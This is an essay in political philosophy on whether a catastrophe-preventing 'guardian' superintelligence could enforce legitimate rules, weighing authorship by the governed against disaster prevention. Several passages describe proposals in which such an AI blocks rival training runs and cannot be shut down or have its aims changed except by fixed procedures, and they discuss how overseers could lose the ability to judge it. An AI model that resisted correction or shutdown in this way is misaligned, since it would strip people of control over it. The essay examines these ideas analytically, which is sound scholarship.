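# Input and Output Legitimacy of Rules Enforced by a Catastrophe-Preventing AI

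## What the AI would enforce, and what it means for its rules to be legitimate

A guardian AI is an AI system with the power to stop certain dangerous acts, whoever attempts them, and no wider power to govern. Some researchers have proposed building one because they fear disasters that a small group could cause and no government could undo, such as an engineered pandemic or the release of an AI beyond human control. A guardian would hold everyone to a short list of rules, including people who never agreed to them. Such rules might be legitimate because the people who live under them helped to write them, which political theorists call input legitimacy. They might also be legitimate because they prevent disaster, and so solve a problem that the governed share, which is called output legitimacy. Rules could have one kind of legitimacy without the other, since a few powerful states might prevent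 a catastrophe sooner by leaving most of the world out of the drafting. Nobody has built a guardian, so the argument has to draw on political theory, published proposals and the record of human institutions.

### Two proposals and who would write their rules

Recent proposals are named after the night-watchman state, a term the philosopher Robert Nozick popularised for a government that does nothing except protect people against violence and theft and keep its monopoly on force. *A night-watchman ASI as a first step toward a great future*, a post by an AI alignment researcher, applies the idea to world politics. An ASI, or artificial superintelligence, is an AI more capable than any human. The post assumes that engineers have learned to align such systems, so that they do what people intend, but that the world is still dangerous. Someone with access to powerful AI may release a virus, or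 a country may start a war to stop a rival from pulling ahead. The post therefore proposes that a leading power or a coalition, perhaps under a treaty between the United States and China, build a superintelligence to keep the peace.

This guardian would stop invasions, genocide and large-scale bioterrorism, but would leave individual murders to national police. It would block or audit any training run that might produce a rival superintelligence, and would prevent anyone from shutting it down or changing its aims except through procedures its makers fix in advance. If Russia prepared to invade Poland, the guardian would first announce that the attack could not succeed. If Russia went ahead, it would destroy the weapons without injuring people. It would also stop premature claims to outer space, AI-enforced authoritarianism, and extortion in negotiations between states. Distinguishing extortion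 from hard bargaining requires a kind of judgement that identifying an invasion does not, so whoever writes the list of prohibitions has considerable influence over what the guardian forbids.

The major powers would negotiate the AI's rules in a document comparable to a "model spec", the text in which an AI developer describes how its system should behave. Each power would then need enough insight into the training to confirm that the AI learned from the agreed text and that nobody had hidden a back door in the AI. The post predicts hard bargaining and allows that China might sign only if the text exempts an invasion of Taiwan, a concession it calls sad but perhaps necessary. Its precedent is the US Constitution, whose drafters settled disputes over the slave trade and the representation of the states because almost any compromise seemed better than no union. But the Constitution is a flawed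 model of fair authorship because enslaved people had no seat at the convention, and the people of Taiwan might have none at a negotiation that exempted an invasion of their island.

For cases the text leaves unclear, the post suggests something like a court, with humans, AIs or AI-assisted humans as judges. Alternatively, the guardian could be instructed to work out what a given panel of people would agree on, or what bargain among the powers would fairly reflect their relative strength. Amending the duties or retiring the guardian would require a consensus of the world's major powers. The text should not name the United States and China, because neither may matter much in a hundred years, but the post leaves open how to decide which powers count as major at a given time.

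One of the post's own examples raises a problem for this arrangement. Suppose that in 1700 England had signed a treaty that gave Canada to the other major powers and the galaxy beyond Earth to England. According to the post, people today should regard that treaty as illegitimate because the powers of 1700 did not speak for later generations and did not understand how much they were giving away. Both objections concern input, and both apply with some force to a mandate that today's major powers negotiate in a hurry. The post's defence is that a guardian with a limited role decides little and leaves the larger questions until people are wiser, but this defence weakens if the mandate broadens.

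*A nightwatchman on every probe* (August 2026), by Forethought, a research group that studies the transition to advanced AI, describes a plan for space settlement in which every probe that leaves the solar system would carry a superintelligent nightwatchman. The nightwatchman would remain stronger than anything else in the resulting colony and would enforce a universal code that requires respect for property rights and forbids destroying the universe or creating suffering on an astronomical scale. Forethought wants it to prevent violations because punishment would come too late. News of a conquest in one galaxy could take millions of years to reach the next, and some conceivable acts, such as triggering a collapse of the physical vacuum, would leave nobody to punish the culprit. Enforcement must therefore be "unchallengeable" and work with "100% reliability", by which Forethought means that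 the expected number of failures, across all civilisations and the whole future, should be far below one.

Changes to the code would come from what Forethought calls "legitimate authorities". In its example, everyone votes to add a prohibition, and the nightwatchmen in every star system change their policy to match. Forethought leaves the questions of who counts as everyone and how they would vote to the AI Futures Project, another research group, whose own work on space governance briefly mentions nightwatchmen on probes. As the universe expands, distant settlements will stop receiving messages. Their inhabitants would then live under a code that no central vote could change, unless the nightwatchmen switched themselves off, an option that Forethought considers.

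Forethought treats the scheme as a lock-in event, meaning a choice that later generations may be unable to reverse. A code that is too broad and too hard to update could prevent moral progress, while one that is too thin or too easy to update would let rogue actors evade or rewrite it. Forethought would probably oppose the whole scheme without strong guarantees that the nightwatchman enforces the narrow code and nothing else. Even with those guarantees, it would be unclear who may write the code, because the proposal relies on the word "legitimate" without defining it.

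### The right to rule and the permission to coerce

*The Legitimacy of Global Governance Institutions* (Buchanan and Keohane, 2006) distinguishes two meanings of "legitimacy". An institution has normative legitimacy if it has the right to rule, which means the right to make rules and to secure compliance by penalising noncompliance or rewarding compliance. It has sociological legitimacy if people widely believe that it has this right. A poll can measure this belief but cannot show that it is correct. People who argue over the legitimacy of the World Trade Organization (WTO) usually know that others disagree with them; they are arguing about whether the organisation has the right to rule. A guardian AI could be widely trusted without having the right to rule, or could have that right even if most people believed it did not.

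Philosophers also disagree about what normative legitimacy involves. In one tradition, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Political Legitimacy* (2010) associates with John Rawls, the main task is to justify coercion. In another, associated with Joseph Raz, a legitimate authority creates duties to obey. Some hold that a state may be permitted to issue commands that its citizens have no obligation to follow. Buchanan and Keohane require more than permission. They hold that the right to rule means both that officials act rightly in making and enforcing rules and that the people subject to those rules have "content-independent" reasons to comply or at least not to interfere. For example, someone who has agreed to follow a club's rules has a reason to follow even the ones they think are pointless.

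A biologist might want to synthesise a pathogen to develop a vaccine, and believe, correctly, that her laboratory is safe. If the guardian has only a permission to coerce, it does no wrong in stopping her, but she has no duty to defer to its rule and may look for a way round it. If the guardian has a right to rule, she has a reason to accept the ban even though it is mistaken in her case. The permission is easier to justify, since a passer-by may knock a lit match from a stranger's hand at a fuel depot without any authority to rule. That reasoning is harder to extend to a standing list of prohibitions that someone must draft, interpret and revise for decades.

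### Government by the people and government for the people

The political scientist Fritz Scharpf first separated input from output legitimacy in 1970. Scharpf (1998), in *Interdependence and Democratic Legitimation*, uses the phrase "government of the people, by the people, for the people" from Abraham Lincoln's Gettysburg Address to explain why people might have a moral duty to obey decisions that go against their own preferences. The input argument is based on government by the people. If binding decisions originate in the authentic preferences of the community, people can comply with them as laws they have given themselves. Under the output argument, which is based on government for the people, obedience makes sense because public power can deal with problems that people cannot solve individually, through markets, or through voluntary cooperation.

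Schmidt (2010), in *Democracy and Legitimacy in the European Union Revisited*, traces the terms "input" and "output" to David Easton's 1965 model, in which a political system takes in citizens' demands and support and produces decisions and actions. Scharpf took Easton's descriptive terms and used them to name grounds for obedience.

Output legitimacy in Scharpf's sense covers both effectiveness and limits on what a government may do, so that those in power serve the common interest and do not abuse minorities or enrich themselves. Individual rights and independent courts are therefore part of output legitimacy. A guardian that prevented every pandemic by confining the world's population to its homes would be effective but would lack output legitimacy.

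Each way of supplying input has a drawback. Unanimous consent has the strongest claim to legitimacy, because people who have agreed to a rule have no grounds to complain about it, but seeking consensus may block any effective solution. Majority rule gets more done because it can override objections, so it needs a community whose members trust one another enough to accept defeat. Scharpf borrows a thought experiment from the legal scholar Joseph Weiler, in which Germany annexes Denmark and promises the Danes full representation in the German parliament. The Danes would still object, because they do not regard themselves as part of the people whose majority now governs them. Scharpf thought that the European Union faced a milder form of this problem because it had no shared identity strong enough to let a majority impose serious sacrifices on a minority.

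Here the distinction became a way to defend the Union. Schmidt reports Scharpf's conclusion that, without a European people to supply input, the case for the Union's institutions has to rest on how well they solve problems. Other scholars made similar arguments for unelected bodies such as the European Central Bank and the Court of Justice. A guardian AI would face much the same difficulty on a larger scale. If, after decades of shared institutions, Europeans still lacked the common identity that majority rule requires, humanity as a whole is unlikely to have it, and a universal vote of the kind Forethought imagines could leave the losing side feeling much as Weiler's Danes would.

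Negotiation among governments, the method of the night-watchman post, weakens input legitimacy in another way. In a simple model from Scharpf, three countries dislike the status quo, which sits at 0 on a line, and their citizens' ideal solutions sit at 1, 3 and 5. All three must agree to any change, and each country's loss is the distance between the outcome and its own ideal.

| Outcome | Loss to country A (ideal 1) | Loss to country B (ideal 3) | Loss to country C (ideal 5) | Total loss |
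|---|---|---|---|---|
| Status quo, 0 | 1 | 3 | 5 | 9 |
| Solution at 1 | 0 | 2 | 4 | 6 |
| Solution at 3 | 2 | 0 | 2 | 4 |

The solution at 3 is best for the group, but country A would veto it because A loses less under the status quo. B and C can win A over by paying it one unit each, and both would still be better off. To reach that bargain, the negotiators need freedom to depart from what their citizens asked for and enough mutual trust to talk frankly, which is difficult when the talks are fully public. Each government then brings home a finished text that its parliament can only accept or reject. A guardian's mandate that major powers negotiated in this way could be good for everyone and still leave most citizens feeling that they had little part in writing it.

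Schmidt develops another basis for legitimacy, throughput legitimacy, which comes from officials applying the rules openly, accountably and without corruption. Schmidt and Wood (2019), in *Conceptualizing throughput legitimacy*, argue that a good process cannot make up for bad results or low participation, though a bad process can cast doubt on both the results and the participation.

### Why a guardian is a harder case than a government

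Ordinary governments depend on people who could disobey them. Scharpf (2013), in *Legitimacy intermediation in the multilevel European polity*, argues that a state which relied mainly on force or rewards would be oppressive, ineffective and wasteful, so it needs most people to comply voluntarily. The more a policy demands of them, the stronger the justification it needs. A guardian whose rules nobody could break would not need voluntary compliance, and could keep working even if the whole world thought it illegitimate. Objectors could use only the formal amendment procedure. They could no longer use evasion or civil disobedience, which can show a government that a law has lost support and sometimes lead to its repeal.

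This also affects how demanding the standard of legitimacy should be. Buchanan and Keohane propose a lighter test for global institutions than for states, partly because bodies such as the WTO generally have no coercive power and need states' consent for major actions. The guardian in either proposal would have more coercive power than any state has ever had, so its defenders cannot simply borrow the lighter test.

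People also could not leave the AI's jurisdiction. A dissatisfied citizen can sometimes emigrate, and a state can withdraw from a treaty, though doing so may bring serious disadvantages. Buchanan and Keohane observe, for example, that states must belong to the WTO to take an effective part in the world economy. A guardian on Earth would cover every country, and in Forethought's version people could not escape by leaving Earth either, because no probe could depart without a nightwatchman on board. This weakens the familiar tacit consent argument, which holds that people who stay in a country have in some sense accepted its laws, because people under the AI would have nowhere else to go.

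Finally, a guardian would be hard to justify by its results, because its successes would be hard to identify. Voters can see whether unemployment has fallen, but a year without a catastrophe may be due to the guardian or to luck.

### A worked case

This example and its numbers are invented. Twelve states, home to 40% of the world's people, have a guardian AI that they can switch on now. It would block AI training runs above a set size unless inspectors have examined them, and it would block the synthesis of listed pathogens, everywhere on Earth in both cases. The twelve states estimate the chance of a catastrophe at 2% a year without the guardian and 0.2% with it. Drafting the rules with all other states would take three more years.

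If the yearly risk stays constant, the chance of at least one catastrophe during those three years is about 5.9% (1 − 0.98³) without the guardian and about 0.6% (1 − 0.998³) with it. By the twelve states' own estimates, waiting for everyone therefore adds about 5.3 percentage points to the risk. Acting now would place the other 60% of humanity, close to five billion people, under rules that their governments had no part in drafting, and would leave them relying on the twelve states' risk estimates.

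The twelve have choices between those extremes. They could consult the other states by publishing a draft and inviting comments, while keeping the final decision. Authorship goes further, giving those states a real share in deciding the guardian's mandate, its rules or how the rules are amended, such as a binding vote on which pathogens go on the list. The twelve could also switch the guardian on at once and claim emergency authority, an exceptional power that urgent danger justifies and that must either end or win approval later. Whichever they choose, the output argument depends on a counterfactual, a claim about what would have happened without the guardian. In the worked case that claim is the 2% figure, which nobody can check by direct observation once the guardian is running.

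## The case that rules are legitimate because those bound by them wrote them

An argument from input does not depend on what a guardian prevents, so it can be made without the twelve states' 2% estimate. It starts with a question that *Legitimate Power, Illegitimate Automation* (2024), a study of automated decision systems, treats as central to the subject: why, among free and equal people, may some hold power over others? On the authorship view, the answer follows in these steps.

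1. Adults are free and equal, so nobody is born with a right to command anyone else.
2. Anyone who claims a right to enforce rules on others owes them a justification that they can accept as equals.
3. People disagree about which dangers justify which restrictions, and everyone's judgement leans towards their own interests and experience.
4. Rulers who settle such disagreements alone put their own judgement in place of everyone else's and leave the rest dependent on their goodwill, however wise they are.
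5. People who share equally in making and changing the rules do not depend on a ruler's goodwill in this way.
6. Rules therefore carry a right to rule only if the people who must live under them have authorship.

Good results cannot substitute for people writing the rules that bind them, because people also disagree about which results are good and what is worth giving up to get them. Expertise cannot substitute for it either, if the philosopher David Estlund is right that knowing better does not make someone the boss.

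### From equality to authorship

The philosopher Jürgen Habermas gave the argument one of its best-known forms. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Jürgen Habermas* sets out his principle of democracy, under which a statute is legitimate only if it can win "the assent of all citizens" in a lawful legislative process that works through argument. People first argue in the press, in associations and in everyday life, and their opinions then filter into parliament, where representatives turn them into statutes. When this works, citizens find in the law reasons they have already heard and helped to test, and they can regard themselves as "authors of the law to which they are subject as addressees".

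If rules are legitimate because those bound by them wrote them, a list of prohibitions that some governments imposed on the rest would be a command in the form of a law. Habermas, in *How is legitimacy made possible via legality?*, argues that law can no longer legitimate a government once it becomes a mere instrument of that government. He notes that even Thomas Hobbes, who defended absolute rule, tried to show his readers why free and equal people would have good reasons to submit to it. Similarly, a coalition that publishes its reasons for switching on a guardian addresses the rest of the world as people whose agreement matters, but gives them no way to withhold it.

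In *The Constitution of Equality* (2008), Thomas Christiano requires institutions to treat people as equals in ways that those people can recognise as equal treatment. This summary comes from Rost's *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* (2026), which applies theories of government to a superintelligence with a limited mandate. An official may sincerely weigh everyone's interests by his own judgement, but the people who lose out cannot tell whether he weighed their interests or ignored them. An equal vote is a form of equal treatment that everyone can check. Suppose a guardian blocks a training run in Lagos and allows a similar one in California because the Californian laboratory has better security. The engineers in Lagos may be unable to verify that reason, and Rost thinks that a large gap in ability between an AI and its subjects would make such doubts permanent. But if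 Nigeria had the same vote as the United States on the security standard, the engineers would at least know that their country had an equal say in setting it.

Philip Pettit's *Republicanism* (1997) defines freedom as the absence of domination. Someone dominates you if they can interfere in your life at will, even if they never do. The slave of a kindly master may never receive an order he dislikes, but he is still unfree because everything depends on the master's mood. *On the People's Terms* (2012) adds that a state can coerce people without dominating them only if they share equally in controlling it. A perfectly benevolent guardian AI would fail this test if nobody could contest its decisions. Its designers might reply that it has no moods and cannot depart from its text. In that case, the power to interfere at will belongs to whoever can amend the text, which in the night-watchman proposal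 means the major powers acting by consensus.

These arguments have somewhat different requirements. A single worldwide referendum on the guardian's mandate would largely satisfy Christiano. Habermas would ask what public argument had preceded it, and Pettit would ask what people could do if they changed their minds ten years later.

### Rules that nobody can break

Refusing to obey a law is a crude way to take part in lawmaking, but it is open to people who were outvoted and to people who never had a vote. In the United States, widespread evasion of Prohibition helped turn politicians against the ban on alcohol, which they repealed in 1933.

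Under a guardian, people can help make the rules only through drafting and formal amendment. The guardian's makers would also have less reason to seek consent. According to the political theorist David Beetham, regimes defended only by force risk sudden collapse, but the makers of a guardian need not fear this. Supporters of the authorship view therefore have good grounds to demand more participation in making an unbreakable rule than in making an ordinary statute, and in a form that does not depend on rulers finding it prudent.

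How much information is lost when nobody can defy a rule probably depends on the rule. Hardly anyone would want to defy a ban on releasing smallpox, so little is lost there. But if countries could refuse to comply with a cap on the size of AI training runs, their refusals would provide useful information, because the cap would greatly disadvantage some of them, experts would dispute where to set it, and the right level would shift as hardware and algorithms improved.

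One substitute is a mandate that expires. Rost describes a limited superintelligent authority that human institutions must periodically reauthorise and may suspend, replace or dissolve. If the guardian loses support, its authority ends unless its supporters can renew it, so opponents do not have to assemble a majority for repeal. Rost also requires that people be able to use the override with the abilities they already have, which rules out a switch that only another superintelligence could operate safely.

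This protection weakens security. If renewal fails because of a procedural quarrel, the world is unguarded until the quarrel ends, and an attacker could wait for that moment. Forethought's requirement that enforcement be unchallengeable would be very hard to combine with a renewal vote. Rost also doubts that overseers could judge the case for renewal, since they would rely on the guardian for much of their evidence. Legislators who cannot follow a central bank's reasoning can still question and replace its governors. But Rost argues that those checks weaken together when the overseers understand far less than the agent in every respect.

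### What authorship asks of rules for AI

AI companies already write rules for systems that hundreds of millions of people use. In *Public Constitutional AI*, the legal scholar Gilad Abiri (2024) asks what would make such rules acceptable. The paper begins with Constitutional AI, a method in which the developer Anthropic trains a model to follow written principles. Publishing the principles lets people see what the system is supposed to do, but it does not explain particular decisions. The principles also come from a company, so no political community has adopted them as its own. Abiri compares Anthropic's document to the Oversight Board that Facebook set up to review its moderation decisions, which has court-like procedures but gets its authority from Facebook.

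His remedy is a constitution that the public helps to draft and that developers must use in training every frontier model in a jurisdiction, whether the state or a private company runs it. The process widens at both ends and narrows in the middle, like an hourglass:

- Governments first educate the public about AI.
- Citizens then put forward ideas and concerns through hearings and online consultations.
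- A smaller group of experts, policymakers and representatives of affected groups drafts the text, largely out of public view so that its members can bargain candidly.
- Finally the public debates the draft and ratifies it, through a referendum or an elected body.

The closed middle stage resembles the intergovernmental bargaining Scharpf described, except that citizens speak before drafting starts and can debate and refine the draft before voting on it.

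Abiri (2026), in *Regulating for AI Legitimacy*, argues that bodies people already accept as lawmakers, such as legislatures and regulators, should set the rules. Officials should publish the rules in plain language, log every change and give reasons in the forms their country is used to. Anyone who objects to a decision should get an impartial review on a fixed timetable, and a remedy if they are right. Public participation must be credible and not ceremonial, so the body that adopts the rules must respond to participants' proposals and justify any departure from them. This condition is weaker than authorship, because a body that may reject every proposal as long as it explains why is only consulting the public.

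Abiri writes about sociological legitimacy, so his conditions show how a guardian could win acceptance but leave open whether it would deserve it. They are also hard to apply to a guardian. He doubts that a single global settlement would be widely recognised, and suggests that national or city forums write a base text to which other places add local rules. Local variation is tolerable for a chatbot, but a guardian that allowed one country to exempt a dangerous pathogen would leave everyone exposed to that country's laboratories.

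The political theorists Eva Erman and Markus Furendal make the normative claim that Abiri avoids. In *Artificial Intelligence and the Political Legitimacy of Global Governance* (2024), they object to judging AI governance by its outcomes alone and hold that legitimacy requires at least a democratic minimum. They give their reason most clearly in a shorter piece, *The Democratization of Global AI Governance and the Role of Tech Companies*, where they argue that a focus on outcomes reduces governance to carrying out an agenda somebody has already set, and so hides the question of who set it. In the worked case, the twelve states' figures measure how well the guardian would prevent catastrophes, but they do not explain why large training runs are on the list and, say, nuclear weapons are not.

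In *On the Normative Importance of the Distinction Between ‘Governance of AI’ and ‘Governance by AI’*, Erman and Furendal (2023) propose testing whether a rule can be traced back to citizens through what they call a chain of legitimacy. Citizens authorise some bodies directly, as when they elect a parliament, and those bodies may then delegate narrower tasks to others, such as agencies. The EU's AI Act passes this test, even if its chain is long, while Microsoft's internal AI principles fail it however good they are. An AI system could perhaps hold a delegated task, but it could not be the ultimate source of authority, even if it made better decisions than people do, because a political community has to decide its own aims. Erman and Furendal argue that even if people elected an AI, as they elect members of parliament, the people it binds would still have to set the agenda themselves.

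A guardian that applied a fixed list from an authorised body might therefore pass. But the night-watchman post also suggests a guardian that works out for itself what bargain would fairly reflect the powers' relative strength, and that guardian would be setting the agenda. The delegation also goes further than the ones Erman and Furendal have in mind, since they reserve coercive decisions for bodies that citizens authorise directly. In *Global governance of artificial intelligence and the question of political legitimacy* (2026), they warn that control by a few powerful states and corporations could entrench global hierarchies, and favour binding law over voluntary codes.

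Some philosophers doubt that standards made for human rulers apply to machines. *The root of algocratic illegitimacy* argues that secrecy makes a government illegitimate because it leads officials to violate duties they owe the public, and that an algorithm does not seem to have such duties. This may be correct about the machine, but it hardly excuses the machine's makers, because the twelve governments that would choose the list and switch the guardian on do owe duties to people.

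### Consent from all of humanity

The most demanding version of the view concerns superintelligence. Rost reports that prominent researchers regard building it without humanity's explicit consent as an impermissible imposition, and cites two works from 2025, *Keep the Future Human*, by the physicist Anthony Aguirre, and *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, by Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares. Yudkowsky and Soares argue mainly from danger, as their title suggests, so their case for stopping would still hold if the world voted to go ahead. A public statement published in October 2025 by the Future of Life Institute, a campaigning organisation, requires less than consent. It calls for a ban on developing superintelligence until scientists broadly agree that it can be done safely and there is "strong public buy-in". Rost counts more than 133,000 signatures.

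The guardian in the night-watchman post is a superintelligence, so the consent claim would apply to it before it enforced any rules. People would need to accept the risk that it malfunctions as well as the restrictions it imposes. But the groups it exists to stop, such as those that release a virus or train an uncontrollable AI, do not ask for consent either. Anyone who holds the consent principle has grounds to object to both the guardian and these groups, which may explain why the principle's supporters tend to prefer a ban that governments enforce by treaty.

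### Who the authors would be

Democratic theorists disagree about whether the people entitled to a say in a decision are all those it affects or all those it binds. An American law on power stations, for example, affects farmers in Bangladesh but does not bind them. Erman and Furendal speak of those affected when they discuss the regulation of AI, and in *The Democratic Challenges Facing the Global Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2025) they start from the observation that AI affects everyone. When they discuss rule by an AI, they speak of those who must comply.

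For a guardian, the two principles select almost the same people, because its rules would bind everyone on Earth and a catastrophe could reach everyone. The remaining dispute is over how much say each person should have. A virologist whose work depends on a listed pathogen has far more at stake in the list than a shopkeeper does, though both have the same stake in avoiding a pandemic. Later generations are affected too, and if the guardian lasts, they will also be subject to it. They cannot vote now, which is a strong reason to let them amend the rules more easily than by the consensus of major powers that the night-watchman post suggests.

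Giving states the votes is simpler than polling eight billion people, but equal votes and votes weighted by population each create an inequality. With one vote per state, Tuvalu, with about 10,000 people, counts for as much as India, with more than 1.4 billion. If votes were weighted by population, India and China together would hold over a third of the total. Many governments also do not answer to their citizens, so a treaty that every state signed could still leave much of humanity with no part in writing the rules. Habermas proposed that the same people take part in the European Union twice, as citizens of the Union and as members of their national peoples. A world version might require a majority of people and a majority of states, although voters in dictatorships would need some way to vote freely.

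A worldwide vote on every entry in the pathogen list would be slow, and attackers might learn from the debate which organisms to study. Voters could instead write only the mandate, meaning the kinds of act that the guardian may ever block, and leave the list to a body that they can replace. Most constitutions work this way. However, the details left to that body can include important choices. A mandate to block "dangerous training runs" might pass easily, but the body would then set the number that defines "dangerous", and so determine which countries may build advanced AI.

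### An experiment with about a thousand Americans

The best-known attempt to have the public write rules for an AI took place in 2023, when Anthropic worked with the Collective Intelligence Project, a non-profit. Huang, Siddarth and colleagues describe it in *Collective Constitutional AI* (2024). About 1,000 adults, chosen to resemble the US population, used Polis, an online platform where participants vote on one another's statements and can add their own. They contributed 1,127 statements on how an AI model should behave and cast 38,252 votes. The organisers removed duplicates, merged similar ideas and turned the most widely supported ones into a constitution. About half of it overlapped with Anthropic's own, and it put more weight on objectivity and on accessibility for disabled people.

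The researchers then trained one model on the public's text and another on Anthropic's. The public's model did as well as Anthropic's on tests of language and mathematics and showed less bias across nine social dimensions. So members of the public can write principles that a developer can use to train a model, and the resulting model need not be worse.

The exercise falls far short of authorship. The organisers chose the question, edited the answers and kept the right to decide whether to use the result. Participants took part in the consultation stage of Abiri's hourglass but not the ratification stage, and they had no power to amend the final text. They all lived in one country, and the rules governed a chatbot that anyone could decline to use. The principles were ones people readily agree on, such as fairness and honesty, and nobody asked participants to decide which countries should give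 up a technology.

### Objections and replies

Critics say that humanity, like Weiler's Danes and Germans, has no common identity, so there is no global people to write the rules. Habermas denied that authorship needs a single author. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he thought the idea of a people with one sovereign will fits only small, homogeneous societies, if any. In his view, it is enough for authorship in a modern state that many overlapping public debates influence the legislature. Habermas (2012) used the European Union to argue that popular sovereignty can extend beyond the nation without any loss of democratic legitimation.

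Habermas's reply only partly applies to a guardian. The Notre Dame Philosophical Reviews' *The Crisis of the European Union* recalls that he also considered a world state neither desirable nor feasible. The world organisation he favoured would have kept the peace and protected basic human rights, leaving most politics to others. People who have no common way of life may still be horrified by massacre, and presumably by engineered plagues, so it is fairly plausible that people worldwide could write a ban on releasing pathogens. A cap on training runs, however, distributes wealth and military power, so it needs the kind of trust that Weiler's Danes lacked. The political theorist William Scheuerman complains that Habermas never explains where public opinion turns into official power, even for states. The world as a whole has no elected parliament where that could happen.

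A different worry is that one holdout, like country A in Scharpf's model, could veto a guardian and leave every country exposed to the danger, including its own citizens. This is a decisive objection to unanimous consent, and so to the strictest reading of the claim about superintelligence. Most defenders of authorship ask for less. Christiano's equality requires an equal say, which a person can have and still lose the vote, and Habermas allowed for fair compromises on the way to agreement. Majority rule would again leave an outvoted minority, but its members would have had a vote and could campaign to change the result, unlike the people outside the twelve states.

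People who write their own rules can also choose badly. Suppose that every state joins the drafting but they can agree only on a shorter list, which cuts the yearly risk from 2% to 1% instead of 0.2%. Over thirty years the chance of a catastrophe would be about 26%, against about 6% under the twelve states' own rules. The usual reply is that a law can be both legitimate and mistaken, and that the people who wrote it can correct it. Habermas also limited what they may choose, since he held that a legitimate law must not contradict basic moral principles. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that large and diverse groups often reason better than a few experts, so wider drafting might improve the list. The twelve states could easily overlook a risk that is obvious to laboratories elsewhere.

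Landemore's argument concerns groups in general and gives no assurance about a particular treaty. The appeal to correction has a more serious weakness here because it assumes that the people who wrote the rules survive their mistakes. Voters can reverse a bad tax after a few years of losses, but a sufficiently bad pandemic would leave few people alive to amend anything. Defenders of the authorship view therefore have to accept part of the rival view, that there is some minimum of protection that no vote may give up.

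### The excluded 60%

In the worked case, a vote that the twelve states could lose would satisfy the authorship view, but inviting comments from the excluded states would not. The table shows how much outside support the twelve would need if everyone inside them were in favour and the world had 193 states, the current membership of the United Nations.

| Rule for adopting the list | Support needed outside the twelve states |
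|---|---|
| Majority of the world's people | Just over 1 in 6 of the excluded people |
| Two-thirds of the world's people | About 44% of the excluded people |
| Majority of states | 85 of the other 181 states |
| Two-thirds of states | 117 of the other 181 states |
| Consent of every state | All 181 |

If the list needed only a simple majority of people, the twelve governments, which represent 40%, would need the support of only about one-sixth of the excluded population. The other five-sixths could vote against the list and still have to obey it. The vote would be equal in form but little more. Requiring majorities of both people and states would be harder to dismiss as a formality. The 40% is also less secure than it seems, because those people count as authors only where their governments answer to them and have put the question of the guardian to them.

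Without such a vote, the authorship view denies the twelve states a right to rule over the other five billion people, but that does not free those people to do as they please. A scientist in an excluded country already has a moral duty not to risk millions of lives, and someone who stops her from releasing a pathogen may be enforcing that duty, whoever wrote the list. An engineer whose training run slightly exceeds the limit may endanger nobody. The only thing wrong with the run may be that it breaks the rule, and on the authorship view, a rule that twelve foreign governments wrote without her country gives her no duty to comply.

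## The case that rules are legitimate because they prevent disaster

The prevention view bases a guardian's legitimacy on its output. It starts from emergencies: if a scientist is about to release a plague, nobody needs to win a vote before stopping them. Its defenders hold that governments exist because people need protection they cannot provide for themselves, and that a population that is dying or fighting over food cannot govern itself. If a guardian prevents catastrophe, it has done the first thing any authority must do, no matter who wrote its rules.

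### Hobbes and the first question of politics

Thomas Hobbes's *Leviathan* (1651) contains the classic version of the argument. Hobbes began from the premise that people are equal in that even the weakest can kill the strongest, by stealth or by joining with others. Without a power that keeps everyone in check, each person has reason to fear the rest and to strike first. Farming and trade become pointless because nobody can count on keeping what they produce. Hobbes concluded that peace is so valuable that people should accept any power able to secure it, and that the stronger the power, the longer the peace is likely to last. Mittiga (2021), in *Political Legitimacy, Authoritarianism, and Climate Change*, notes that Hobbes admitted such a ruler might persecute the innocent, but thought perpetual war much worse. Subjects could stop obeying only when obeying would mean their death.

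Hobbes did not extend this reasoning to the whole world. He observed that kings are always ready for war with one another, but that this readiness protects their subjects' work and so spares those subjects the misery of people with no ruler. Anyone who uses Hobbes to defend a guardian therefore has to show that technology has left states unable to provide this protection. That is plausible for engineered pathogens, because if a few people with a laboratory can kill millions abroad, a state can no longer protect its citizens just by keeping order at home.

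The philosopher Bernard Williams (2005), in *In the Beginning Was the Deed*, follows Hobbes in treating how to secure order, safety, trust and the conditions of cooperation as the "first" political question, because people cannot solve or even pose any other until they have solved this one. They also have to keep solving it, since order can break down at any time. A state must solve it to be legitimate, but solving it is not necessarily enough. Hobbes thought it was enough, roughly because he believed that only one kind of government could keep the peace. If several kinds could, people may reasonably find some of them acceptable and others not.

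Williams adds that the solution must not become part of the problem. John Locke had complained that people who accept an absolute ruler for safety's sake are guarding against polecats and foxes by letting lions eat them. Anyone who claims authority therefore owes each subject a justification, and superior strength does not count as one. This demand arises when rulers coerce people and also claim that those people would be wrong to fight back. At one time, Spartan officials declared war on the Helots, Sparta's enslaved population, each time they took office. The Spartans did not claim that the Helots had a duty to obey, so Williams classes their treatment as warfare rather than politics.

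### Mittiga's two levels of legitimacy

Mittiga applies these ideas to emergencies, with climate change as his main case. He divides legitimacy into two levels. A government has foundational legitimacy if it protects its citizens, by securing food, water and shelter, preventing avoidable catastrophes and repelling invaders, and has the power to go on doing so. It has contingent legitimacy if it uses its power in ways its people can accept. Today most people take that to mean democracy and individual rights, but Robert Filmer, a contemporary of Hobbes, thought a king's title came from his descent from Adam. Mittiga calls these standards contingent because they change with time, culture and circumstances, whereas every government has had to keep its people safe.

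In ordinary conditions a government can meet both standards. When it cannot, Mittiga argues that safety comes first, because people cannot live well unless they are alive. Democracy and rights do not last long amid famine or collapse, so a government that puts them ahead of safety will probably lose them as well. He also cites what liberal democracies have done in emergencies. Abraham Lincoln suspended habeas corpus, the right to challenge one's imprisonment in court, during the American Civil War, and many governments postponed elections and restricted movement during the COVID-19 pandemic. Such measures often left the government's basic legitimacy intact. Mittiga presents his conclusion as a warning that people who want to avoid authoritarian rule should prevent the emergencies that would justify it.

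Mittiga holds that a state that fails to act adequately on climate change is illegitimate, however democratic it is. By the same reasoning, governments that could stop engineered pandemics and choose not to would lose their legitimacy. But effective climate policy does not by itself make a fully authoritarian regime legitimate, as long as liberal institutions could survive in at least some areas of life. On this account, the makers of a guardian could not justify abolishing elections by pointing to the catastrophes it prevented.

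Patrick Henry's demand for liberty or death, made to a Virginia convention in 1775, suggests that some people would rather risk dying than live safely under a power they reject. Mittiga replies that Henry was attacking the use of authoritarian power in normal conditions to maintain an artificial peace. That seems to dismiss the objection too quickly, since people have also risked their lives for freedom in real emergencies. A guardian's defenders have a better reply. Henry was offering his own life, whereas someone who prefers a free world with a 2% yearly chance of catastrophe is accepting that chance on behalf of everyone else.

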